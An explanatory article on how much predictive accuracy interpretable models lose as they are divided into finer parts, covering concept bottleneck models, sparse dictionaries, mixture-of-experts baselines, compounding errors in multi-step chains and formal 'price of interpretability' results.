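# The accuracy cost of splitting a model into finer interpretable parts

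## What is being split and how the cost is measured

Interpretable machine learning studies models whose workings a person can follow. One way to build such a model is to make it work through parts that each mean something on their own, such as a named concept, a small cluster of connections, or a single reasoning step. This structure restricts what the model can compute, so it may predict less accurately than an unrestricted one. The loss in accuracy depends on how the model is divided and how finely. Almost all of the loss may come from the first coarse split, or it may grow as the parts get smaller.

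### Networks, accuracy and loss

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a prediction by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Because nobody picks the weights by hand, nobody knows beforehand what a given weight or activation stands for. A single activation may even respond to several things that look unrelated to people, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from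 the Inside*.

Large language models are neural networks that predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum of activations called the residual stream, which every later layer can use.

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. For language it is a blunt measure, since many continuations of a sentence are reasonable, so researchers look instead at the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, slightly simplified, the score over a text of N tokens is

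loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. This is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half pays 0.69 nats for it; a model that gives it one tenth pays 2.30. An average loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

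### What makes structure interpretable

Interpretability has no general definition, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that it can have one. Her 2018 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a working description of an interpretable model as one whose form someone has constrained so that it is useful to a person or obeys what people already know about the subject. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of constraint. A semantic constraint fixes the meaning of the parts in advance. For example, a concept bottleneck makes every prediction pass through a layer of variables that people have named. A structural constraint fixes only the shape, such as few connections or separate modules, and people find out afterwards what the parts have come to mean. According to Barez and colleagues, semantic constraints reduce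 accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Structural constraints reduce it as sparsity increases, though making the model larger can recover the loss.

People want such structure so that they can inspect, correct and audit a model. Rudin gives an example of correction from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records included free-text trouble tickets and cable data from the 1890s. The competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because her team could read the model, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and fixing those improved the predictions far more than any change of algorithm.

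Her example of a failed audit is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, most defendants' forms contain at least one error, which a judge can't easily notice. The judge also can't tell from the score that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Barez and colleagues add the concern that two language models can behave identically on every test while computing their answers differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that breaks when conditions change.

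### Four kinds of refinement

"Finer" can refer to four different changes, and they need not cost the same.

A designer can add more parts at the same stage of the computation, for example by going from ten concepts to a hundred, or by growing a sparse dictionary (a learned set of features used to rewrite a network's activations) from a thousand features to a million. Adding parts also allows more information to pass through. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this makes it unfair to compare the reconstruction error of small and large dictionaries, because the larger one can reach a low error more easily.

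A designer can also put more interfaces in series. An interface is a point where one part can pass information to the next only through a restricted set of variables. Cutting a line of reasoning into eight steps instead of two adds interfaces, as does rewriting ten consecutive layers of a network instead of one. Information that an early interface drops is unavailable later unless the designer leaves a side channel, which is a route to the output that bypasses the named parts.

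The number of parts can also stay the same while each part gets fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models with few nonzero weights, then looked for the smallest set of components that could still do a simple task. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Because the comparison is between models with similar loss, any drawback of sparsity has to appear elsewhere, such as in the size of the model or the computing needed to train it.

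The last option keeps the parts and connections the same but restricts the rule for combining the parts, for example to a weighted sum, a short list of if-then statements or a logic program. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) isolates this effect with a task in which the model must add handwritten digits. The concepts were the digits themselves, which were sufficient for the task. With a linear combining rule, the models were either very accurate, by using the side channel, or fully interpretable and very inaccurate. Accuracy and interpretability were both nearly perfect after the researchers changed the component that learns the rules, which suggests that the concepts had not caused the earlier trade-off.

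Real designs often make several of these changes at once. A neurosymbolic system, in which a neural network turns the input into symbols and an explicit program reasons over them, adds both an interface and a strict combining rule. A granularity figure can therefore support a claim about lost accuracy only if its unit is given (concepts, features, layers replaced, connections, experts, or steps).

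### Cost and marginal cost

The cost of a split is the accuracy lost, or the loss added, relative to a matched baseline: a model without the interpretable structure that is equal in some stated respect. The marginal cost is what the next refinement adds. If L(g) is the loss at granularity g and L₀ the loss of the baseline, then

cost(g) = L(g) − L₀

marginal cost from g to g′ = L(g′) − L(g)

The figures in this table are invented. They give the cost in percentage points of accuracy, with the marginal cost in parentheses. Either cost can be negative.

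| Number of parts (invented data) | Cost mostly at the first split | Cost growing with each split | Cost falling as parts get finer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0 (+4.0) | 0.3 (+0.3) | 4.0 (+4.0) |
| 4 | 4.2 (+0.2) | 0.9 (+0.6) | 2.6 (−1.4) |
| 8 | 4.4 (+0.2) | 2.1 (+1.2) | 1.5 (−1.1) |
| 16 | 4.5 (+0.1) | 4.5 (+2.4) | 0.8 (−0.7) |

Testing only the two-part model cannot distinguish a front-loaded cost from a falling one, and testing only the sixteen-part model cannot distinguish a front-loaded cost from a growing one. The pattern affects how finely a designer should split the model. If the cost is front-loaded, a designer who has accepted any split may as well go on to fine parts. If it grows, the coarse model keeps more accuracy, and if it falls, the coarse split is the worst place to stop. The unit also matters, because the growing cost accelerates when measured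 per doubling of the number of parts but is a steady 0.3 points for each part added.

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) gives an early formal version of this idea. It treats a model as the end of a path of small steps, such as adding one coefficient or splitting one leaf of a decision tree, and assigns an error to every model along the path. Its toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight. The best model with both variables has a mean squared error of 0.25. One path to this model first sets the height coefficient to its final value, which gives an error of 1.13, and then adds weight. Another path starts with the best height-only model, which has an error of 0.42, and keeps it fixed while adding weight, which lowers the error only to 0.39. Adding weight therefore reduces the error by 0.88 on the first path and by 0.03 on the second.

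The same ambiguity affects any curve of accuracy loss against granularity. Retraining the whole model end to end at each setting lets every part adapt to the others' errors, so each further split may reduce accuracy by a different amount than it would if added to a frozen model.

### Why the baseline decides the answer

A model is usually matched to its baseline on the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), the training compute, or the amount of training data. It can rarely match the baseline on all three.

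Mixture-of-experts models show most clearly that the measured accuracy cost of splitting depends on the baseline. They divide some layers into many small networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model runs all its weights every time. The experts may not be interpretable, but the cost of splitting is measured the same way. According to *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024), such models can match a dense model with two to four times less computation, but they generally need two to four times as many parameters. Splitting therefore gains accuracy over a dense model that uses equal compute but loses accuracy relative to one with equal parameters.

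The result also depends on how compute is measured. In *OLMoE* (2024), a mixture-of-experts model matched the final performance of a dense model with the same number of active parameters per token, 1.3 billion, after training on about a third of the tokens. In wall-clock time, training was only about twice as fast, because holding all 6.9 billion parameters in memory slowed it down. The length of training can also reverse the result. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), tiny models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens of training but better after 4 billion.

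Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, tried to close these gaps one at a time. They first fixed the parameters (about 2 billion) and the compute. Their best mixture-of-experts model, which used about 20% of its weights on each token, beat the dense model by 0.0064 bits per character but was trained on 4.6 times as much data. To equalise the data too, they trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on several passes over a smaller dataset. The mixture-of-experts models still had lower loss, though the repetition hurt scores on tests of knowledge.

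A mismatch can also make the accuracy loss from interpretability look larger than it is. Madsen and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter language model with a concept layer, and its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Some of that gap is presumably due to less training, but we can't tell how much from this comparison alone.

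### Pretraining compute recovered

Suppose researchers swap part of a language model for an interpretable approximation and the loss rises by 0.17 nats. Is that a lot? An older convention compares the rise with the damage from deleting the part altogether, that is, from setting its activations to zero:

share of loss recovered = (L_zeroed − L_swapped) / (L_zeroed − L_original)

Gao and colleagues substituted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and the dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure. They considered the number misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor substitute scores well by comparison.

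They proposed measuring instead how much pretraining compute is needed to train a language model to the same loss as the altered one. This measure, pretraining compute recovered, is the share of its training run that the original model had completed when it reached that loss. For the same substitution into GPT-4, it was 10%.

Both numbers can be true at once because loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so each further drop of the same size requires multiplying the compute. In an invented example, the original loss is 2.00 nats, zeroing the activations raises it to 11.40, and the interpretable substitute gives 2.17. The share of loss recovered is 9.23/9.40, or 98.2%. If the loss was falling by 0.05 nats per doubling of compute towards the end of training, a rise of 0.17 undoes 3.4 doublings and returns the loss to its level after about 9.5% of the training compute.

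Experiments by Li and colleagues show how flat the curve of loss against compute can be. They trained two dense models of about 2 billion parameters, one with 9.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and the other with 1.64 × 10²¹. The final losses differed by about 0.011 bits per character. A modification that added this much to the loss of the longer-trained model would therefore give it the same loss as the other model, which used only about 55% as much compute.

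The measure penalises the same rise in loss more heavily when the original model had already reached the flat part of its curve, so scores for two differently trained models are not quite comparable. It also has no obvious counterpart for small classifiers, where researchers report accuracy instead.

### The dispute over the trade-off

Many researchers long assumed that interpretable models predict less accurately. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed accuracy falling smoothly as interpretability rose, with deep learning the most accurate and least interpretable. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also questioned whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. For tabular data whose columns are already meaningful, such as age, income and number of past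 offences, she called the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy a myth. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

In the August 2026 AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin argues that the data for loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support a complicated model. Two people with the same record may behave differently, and no model can predict how each will behave. Many quite different models then fit about equally well, and some of them are usually simple. She and her collaborators have proved versions of this under general conditions. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) describes a practical test, a public competition on credit data whose organisers asked for black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin's group built scoring systems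 that fit on one slide and performed as well as the black boxes.

This is a strong case for the problems it covers, but "often no cost" allows for exceptions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applied interpretable rules to offers of donated kidneys, a high-stakes problem with tabular data. It found an average decision cost 9.1% above that of XGBoost, a standard black-box method. About two-thirds of the cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys that were harder cases. INFORMS notes that Rudin's own mammography model did "nearly as well" as the black box it simplified.

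The argument is weaker outside tabular data, because pixels and raw text are not meaningful variables in themselves. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) argues that interpretable models are fundamentally limited in the range of patterns they can represent (their expressivity), and gives language as a case where nobody knows the underlying structure well enough to build it in. But Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argues that the trade-off results from how models are designed, and that one model can be both fully expressive and interpretable. Rudin does not extend her claim to language models. In the 2026 interview, she says that "we currently have no idea" how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them.

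## Why a split can cost accuracy, and why it can save it

Interpretable structure can lower accuracy on one task and raise it on another because it changes several sources of error at once. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, separate these sources without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can judge each model in a set H to be interpretable or not, without consulting the training data. The interpretable models form a smaller set inside H, and enforcing interpretability means choosing the best-fitting model from that smaller set. The chosen model's error on new cases is then

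error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse one, which can happen because the learner has only a limited sample. Restricting the set can never lower the approximation error, but leaves it unchanged if the smaller set contains an equally good model, as Barbiero reports for language models designed to be interpretable. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) accordingly places the trade-off in cases where no accurate model is interpretable.

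The estimation error often falls, because a smaller set of models has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. Suppose that with 1,000 examples the full set has 5% approximation error and 10% estimation error, while the interpretable set has 8% and 3%. The interpretable model is then more accurate, with 11% total error against 15%. If estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as in the standard bounds, then 100,000 examples reduce it to 1% for the full set and 0.3% for the interpretable set. Total error is then 6% for the full model and 8.3% for the interpretable one, so the restriction that helped on the small dataset reduces accuracy on the large one.

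### Information lost at an interface

An interface raises the approximation error when it discards something the task needs. Mutual information, written I(Y;X), is the number of bits by which knowing the input X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. If a model computes its concepts C from X alone, and its prediction from C alone, then

I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is the data processing inequality. Processing an input can remove information about the label but can't add any. The two sides are equal when C keeps all the information X has about the label, a property that *Information Losses in Neural Classifiers from Sampling* (2019) describes as sufficiency.

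Suppose a photograph always contains enough information to identify which of 200 equally likely bird species it shows, but a model must name the species using only seven yes/no concepts, each detected without error. Seven concepts have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns. The model gives one answer per pattern, so it can name at most 128 species, and its accuracy is at most 128/200, or 64%. With six concepts, the maximum is 32%. Eight concepts have 256 possible patterns, which is enough for perfect accuracy if no two species share a pattern.

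Accuracy can fall much faster than information. Identifying one of 200 species takes 7.64 bits. Suppose seven concepts describe each species, and 72 pairs of species share a pattern while the other 56 species each have their own. The concepts keep 6.92 bits, or 91% of the information, but accuracy drops by 36 points. Fano's inequality, which uses the lost information to set a lower bound on error, guarantees only that the error is at least about 5%. A small measured loss of information is therefore weak evidence of a small loss of accuracy.

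*Pando* (2026) notes in a proof that adding a concept cannot lower the best achievable accuracy, because the best predictor can ignore it. That accuracy stays the same if the new concept adds no information about the label beyond what the other concepts provide. Real models can still get worse, since they have to estimate the concepts and learn how to use them. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), on video classification, warns that a very large set of concepts may add noise and redundancy.

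Adding interfaces in series, by contrast, can only lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged, because if a second set of variables D is computed only from C, then I(Y;D) ≤ I(Y;C). The 64% limit also assumes strict yes/no concepts. Graded scores can carry more than one bit each, which leaves room for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the passing of information that lies outside the concept set.

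### A combining rule that is too simple

A model may have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts, so it is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. A linear rule gives the concepts weights w₁ and w₂ and answers "yes" when the weights of the concepts present add up to more than a threshold t. It needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t to be right when only one concept is present, and t ≥ 0 to be right when neither is. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so it wrongly answers "yes" when both are present. Any linear rule therefore gets at least one of the four cases wrong, and if the four are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%.

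Adding a third concept, "both present" (c₃), lets the linear rule reach 100% accuracy, because c₁ + c₂ − 2c₃ equals 1 when exactly one original concept is present and 0 otherwise. The third concept adds no information, since the first two determine it. The finer set of parts removes the accuracy loss because it includes a concept that already combines the first two.

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) uses exclusive-or as a test, with random points in a square and one concept per coordinate for whether it exceeds 0.5. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a linear layer failed on exclusive-or and on a counting task even with perfect concepts. Adding a concept such as "exactly one blue object" would fix the counting task but be of little use for other tasks. Adding every combination of concepts soon makes the model hard to read, since ten concepts have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950.

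A side channel can hide this problem. In an example from *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, the model solves exclusive-or because unnamed neurons supply the missing combinations and the linear layer joins them.

An interface between two parts of a model can have no effect when both parts are simple. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that many recent models use one linear map from image features to concepts and another from concepts to labels. Multiplied together, these are a single linear map from features to labels. High accuracy in such a model may only mean that the concept layer restricted it very little.

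### Errors that accumulate in series

If a chain has n steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, ten steps succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves for the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s, which is about ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%.

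More steps don't always lower overall accuracy, because smaller steps are usually easier. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time in one step. Four steps at 96% each give 85%, but sixteen steps at 98% each give 72%. To match the original 80%, each of n steps needs an accuracy of 0.8 to the power 1/n, which is 94.6% for four steps and 98.6% for sixteen. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) discusses both how a step makes errors when it has to handle too much information and how a long chain compounds them.

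If we cannot assume that steps fail independently, we can only give a range for how often the whole chain succeeds. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that a chain in which every step must be right is at most as reliable as its worst step, and that its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. Ten steps that are each 99% reliable therefore all succeed between 90% and 99% of the time, but for a hundred such steps the range is 0% to 99%.

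pⁿ can underestimate accuracy because some errors cancel and others don't matter. If each step has a 1% chance of wrongly flipping a yes/no answer, a second flip repairs the first, so after 100 steps the answer is right 57% of the time, though only 37% of chains contain no error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) hypothesises that only a few "key" tokens in a long text carry much risk of error. If the number of key tokens grows with the logarithm of the text's length, the chance of success falls as a power of the length, which is much slower than exponential decay.

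Later parts can also learn to compensate for earlier parts' mistakes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) describes three ways to train a concept model: training its two halves jointly, training the second half on true concepts, or training it on the first half's predictions. Suppose the first half, which detects concepts, always predicts blue for one species' grey wings. A second half trained on true colours will misidentify that species, but one trained on the first half's predictions can learn to treat "blue" as a sign of it, provided no other species gets the same predictions.

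Checking each step also helps. According to Aksu, when a check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by the check's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. A step with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises those odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8% accuracy. The chance of getting all ten steps of a ten-step task right then rises from 35% to 88%. This assumes that the model retries until an answer passes and that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the solver's. Voting over repeated attempts is another remedy if each attempt is right more often than not.

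The formula overestimates accuracy when p is estimated from short chains and per-step accuracy falls in longer ones. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best one tested without written reasoning fell below 50% success within 15 turns. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two reasoning models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

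One error can also make another more likely. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a mistaken one. The effect on accuracy depends on how the task is scored. If a single error ruins the result, further errors do no more harm, so for a given average error rate, clustering leaves more chains free of error. If those two rates held at every step, 4.3% of 100-step chains would be flawless, against 3.5% if errors occurred independently at the same average rate.

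Clustered errors are harmful when partial success counts or when the model needs to recover. In the extreme case, each step has a 1% chance of an error that makes every later step wrong. Ten steps then contain 0.53 wrong steps on average, and twenty contain 1.97, nearly four times as many. If errors were independent, the average would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm that learns by copying an expert can avoid this growth with the square of the length.

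You can't tell which of these situations holds from success rates averaged over many tasks. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer, as pⁿ implies, and Ord later concluded that the failure rate declines within a task. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same apparent decline. If every task follows pⁿ exactly, but half have 99.9% accuracy per step and half have 90%, average success is 67% at ten steps and 45% at a hundred. The average step accuracy of 94.95% would predict 60% and 0.6%.

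### Harder search and wasted capacity

A good interpretable model may exist but be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "fever and cough, or fever and rash, or travel and fatigue". Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is computationally intractable in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. It is easy to find an equivalent rule written as a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "this or this or this". But with 20 yes/no variables there are up to 64,000 such conditions, so the list may be too long to read. The short form needs fewer examples but far more computation, so if training stops early, the short rule will be less accurate.

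*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that an algorithm for optimal sparse decision trees produced much sparser trees than the usual method but took up to 100 times as long. Shortcuts can fail when the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts. Either concept alone predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so an algorithm that adds one concept at a time and keeps only those that help immediately would never keep any.

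Sparsity can also leave capacity unused. Suppose a model may use four features on every input, and half the inputs need two features while the other half need six. Four is enough on average, but each complex input loses two features it needs, while each simple input leaves two unused. Limiting the total across many inputs would avoid this loss but make the model harder to interpret on some of them. With connections, it is hard to choose which to keep, because there are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 out of 100.

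### Savings from specialisation, regularisation and reuse

Specialised parts can each solve an easier problem. Suppose a model must predict a number's distance from zero, for numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best single straight line is flat at 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 0.083. Two lines, one for negative numbers and one for positive, fit perfectly. Splitting further gains nothing here and leaves each part with less data, since 1,000 examples shared among 100 parts is ten each.

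Regularisation restricts a model so that it fits less of the noise in its training data, which lowers the estimation error. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that limiting the information that reaches the concept layer improved the prediction of both concepts and classes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of a set of knee X-rays performed similarly to a standard model. But the X-rays came with expert labels for the concepts, and these extra labels, rather than the restriction, may be part of the reason the model needed less data.

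For reasoning in steps, the value of such labels can be measured by how many fewer training examples a learner needs. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a learner that must find a rule that produces an answer when applied repeatedly. If the training examples include every intermediate step, and the rule comes from a sufficiently simple class, the number of examples needed has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps. If they include only final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The intermediate steps help because each one is another example of the same rule. This benefit isn't universal. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where learning the final answer takes no examples, because the answer is always the same, while learning a single step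 takes many.

Splitting a system can also make it more reliable, because one part can work when another fails. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, consider a driving system that fails only if several components fail together. If three components each fail with a probability of one in a million, and their failures are nearly independent, all three fail together with a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers can test each component on millions of examples, but they would need on the order of 10¹⁸ examples to confirm that rate for an undivided system. The argument no longer holds if a shared cause, such as fog, makes the components likely to fail together.

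### How the price changes along a path

Dziugaite and colleagues compare two sets of models, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues follow a model as it grows by small steps. They score a path by adding up the prediction errors c of all the models along it:

interpretability loss = γc(m₁) + γ²c(m₂) + … + γᴷc(m_K)

A model's interpretability loss is the lowest loss among the paths that build it, and a lower loss means a more interpretable model. A large γ favours models that take few steps to build, while a small γ favours paths whose early models are already accurate, even if those paths have more steps. The price of interpretability is the curve of the lowest achievable prediction error at each level of interpretability loss.

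One of their applications starts with a linear model that predicts Californian schools' test scores from the share of pupils on subsidised lunches. Its mean squared error is 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best possible linear model. Adding district income leaves the error at 0.122. Readjusting the lunch coefficient lowers it to 0.117, adding the share of English learners to 0.099, and adding spending per student to 0.097. Stopping after the first step because it didn't reduce the error would have missed these later gains.

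Later theory has found that the loss in accuracy grows in some cases and stays bounded in others. In *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) study methods that sort data points into k groups using simple threshold questions, such as "is age above 40?". They compare the distances from points to their group centres with those in the best unrestricted grouping into k groups. For k-medians, a common measure, the ratio is at most 2 for two groups, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred, and the worst case grows roughly logarithmically with k. For k-means, which uses squared distances, the worst case grows at least in proportion to k.

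In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how deep a decision tree of simple yes/no questions must be to approximate a given classifier. They prove that only three cases are possible: the questions cannot approximate the classifier at all, they can approximate it but with no general limit on the depth, or one fixed depth is enough for every dataset and every desired accuracy. In the third case, refinement can stop at that depth, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the tree. Performance can also level off on real data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes a credit-scoring project in which models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well.

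### Predictions for coarse and fine splits

| Mechanism | Coarse split | Finer split |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost at an interface | High cost if a few concepts must carry everything | Cost falls, then levels off, as concepts are added side by side; it can rise with more interfaces in series |
| Combining rule too simple | Cost even when the concepts are complete | Cost falls if new parts supply missing combinations; it can rise if the rule becomes stricter |
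| Errors in series | Low cost if the few steps are reliable | Cost grows with the number of steps, unless each becomes easier fast enough or checks catch the errors |
| Harder search, wasted capacity | Low cost while the limits are loose | Cost grows as connections or active features become scarce; more computation may recover some of it |
| Specialisation, regularisation, reuse | Some saving, especially with little data | Saving grows until each part has too few examples |

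Several mechanisms usually act at once, so a curve of accuracy against granularity isn't enough to identify the cause. Changing one condition at a time can narrow it down, as changing the combining rule did in the digit-adding task. If longer training closes the gap, the search caused it. If the interpretable model's advantage disappears as the dataset grows, it probably came from regularisation.

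## Concept bottlenecks: accuracy as the number of concepts grows

A concept bottleneck model makes each prediction in two stages. To identify the species of a bird in a photograph, for example, a neural network first scores a list of concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". A label predictor, often a single linear layer, then predicts the species from those scores alone. The prediction for an input x is f(g(x)), where g is the network that scores the concepts and f is the label predictor.

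A person can read and change the concept scores. If the model mistakes a blemish on a knee X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that score, and the label predictor recomputes the diagnosis. Reading and correcting scores is easier with a short list of concepts, so it matters how much accuracy is lost by using one.

### Training the two stages

*Concept Bottleneck Models*, which named the design in 2020, compared the three training methods from the previous section. All three need examples in which people have labelled both the concepts and the answer. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, and in sequential training it learns from the concept network's estimates. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

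A large λ keeps the scores close to the named concepts, and as λ approaches zero the model becomes a standard network trained without them. At values in between, training can change what a score means when that improves the final prediction, which is one source of leakage.

The researchers tried each method on two tasks. One used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts. The other used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten graded concepts such as the narrowing of the joint space, and the models had to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors on that scale.

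| Model | Bird species, error | Knee X-rays, error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard model | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard model that also learns to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters for grading. On the birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and 6.5 with independent training.

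The last row of the table is arguably the fairer baseline, because that model learned from the same concept labels but could bypass the concepts when predicting the species. Measured against that model, the joint bottleneck's accuracy loss on birds rises to 3.7 points. The standard model also had a layer of 112 numbers, and removing it changed the error only from 17.5% to 17.3%. The loss on birds therefore came from tying the 112 numbers to named concepts rather than from the layer's small size.

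### Accuracy against the number of concepts

Those experiments used one list of concepts per task. For a whole curve, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, nested lists of different sizes inside one model, like Russian dolls. Before training, they ranked the concepts by repeatedly choosing the concept c with the highest value of

I(c; y) − average of I(c; c′) over the concepts c′ already chosen

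where I is mutual information and y is the label. The subtraction avoids duplicates: once "red breast" is on the list, "red chest" adds little. Separate linear label predictors then read the first 8 concepts, the first 16, and so on. Training adds up all their losses, so the early concepts have to serve every predictor.

The table gives accuracy on three datasets: the bird dataset, a large collection of pictures with labelled attributes (LAD), and photographs of faces, where the task is to predict whether people labelled each face "attractive".

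| Number of concepts | Birds | LAD | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% | 79.4% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% | 79.5% |
| 24 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 79.5% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% | – |
| 128 | – | 94.6% | – |
| All (112, 256 and 40) | 73.2% | 97.9% | 79.6% |

All three curves level off, but at very different numbers of concepts. On the faces, accuracy levels off by eight concepts. On the birds, each concept between the eighth and the sixteenth adds 2.8 points on average, and the last 48 add nothing. On LAD, the gain per concept first grows, from 0.9 points between 8 and 16 concepts to 1.6 between 24 and 32, and becomes negligible only after 128.

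The shape of the accuracy curve also depends on the order in which concepts are added. With eight concepts, the bird model's F1 score (weighting every species equally) was about 3% for a random order, compared with 34% for the ranked order. With all 112 concepts, the two orders did equally well. Order also mattered in Bertsimas and colleagues' paths, because the value of each step depended on the steps before it.

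The training method also affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues stopped the species loss from altering the concept network, accuracy with 16 concepts rose from 63.2% to 72.1%, close to the 73.8% reached with all 112. This removed most of the apparent cost of using only 16 concepts. The reason may be that in joint training, a single concept network has to suit label predictors of every size.

The bird curve stops at 73% because nearly all of the remaining error comes from misreading concepts in the photograph. Chen and colleagues also simulated a user who replaces the model's concept estimates with the true values. Correcting the first 16 concepts raised accuracy from 63.2% to 88.7%, and correcting the first 32 raised it from 71.8% to 98.5%. So 32 concepts hold almost all the information needed to name the species, and adding more of the same kind does little to reduce the misreading.

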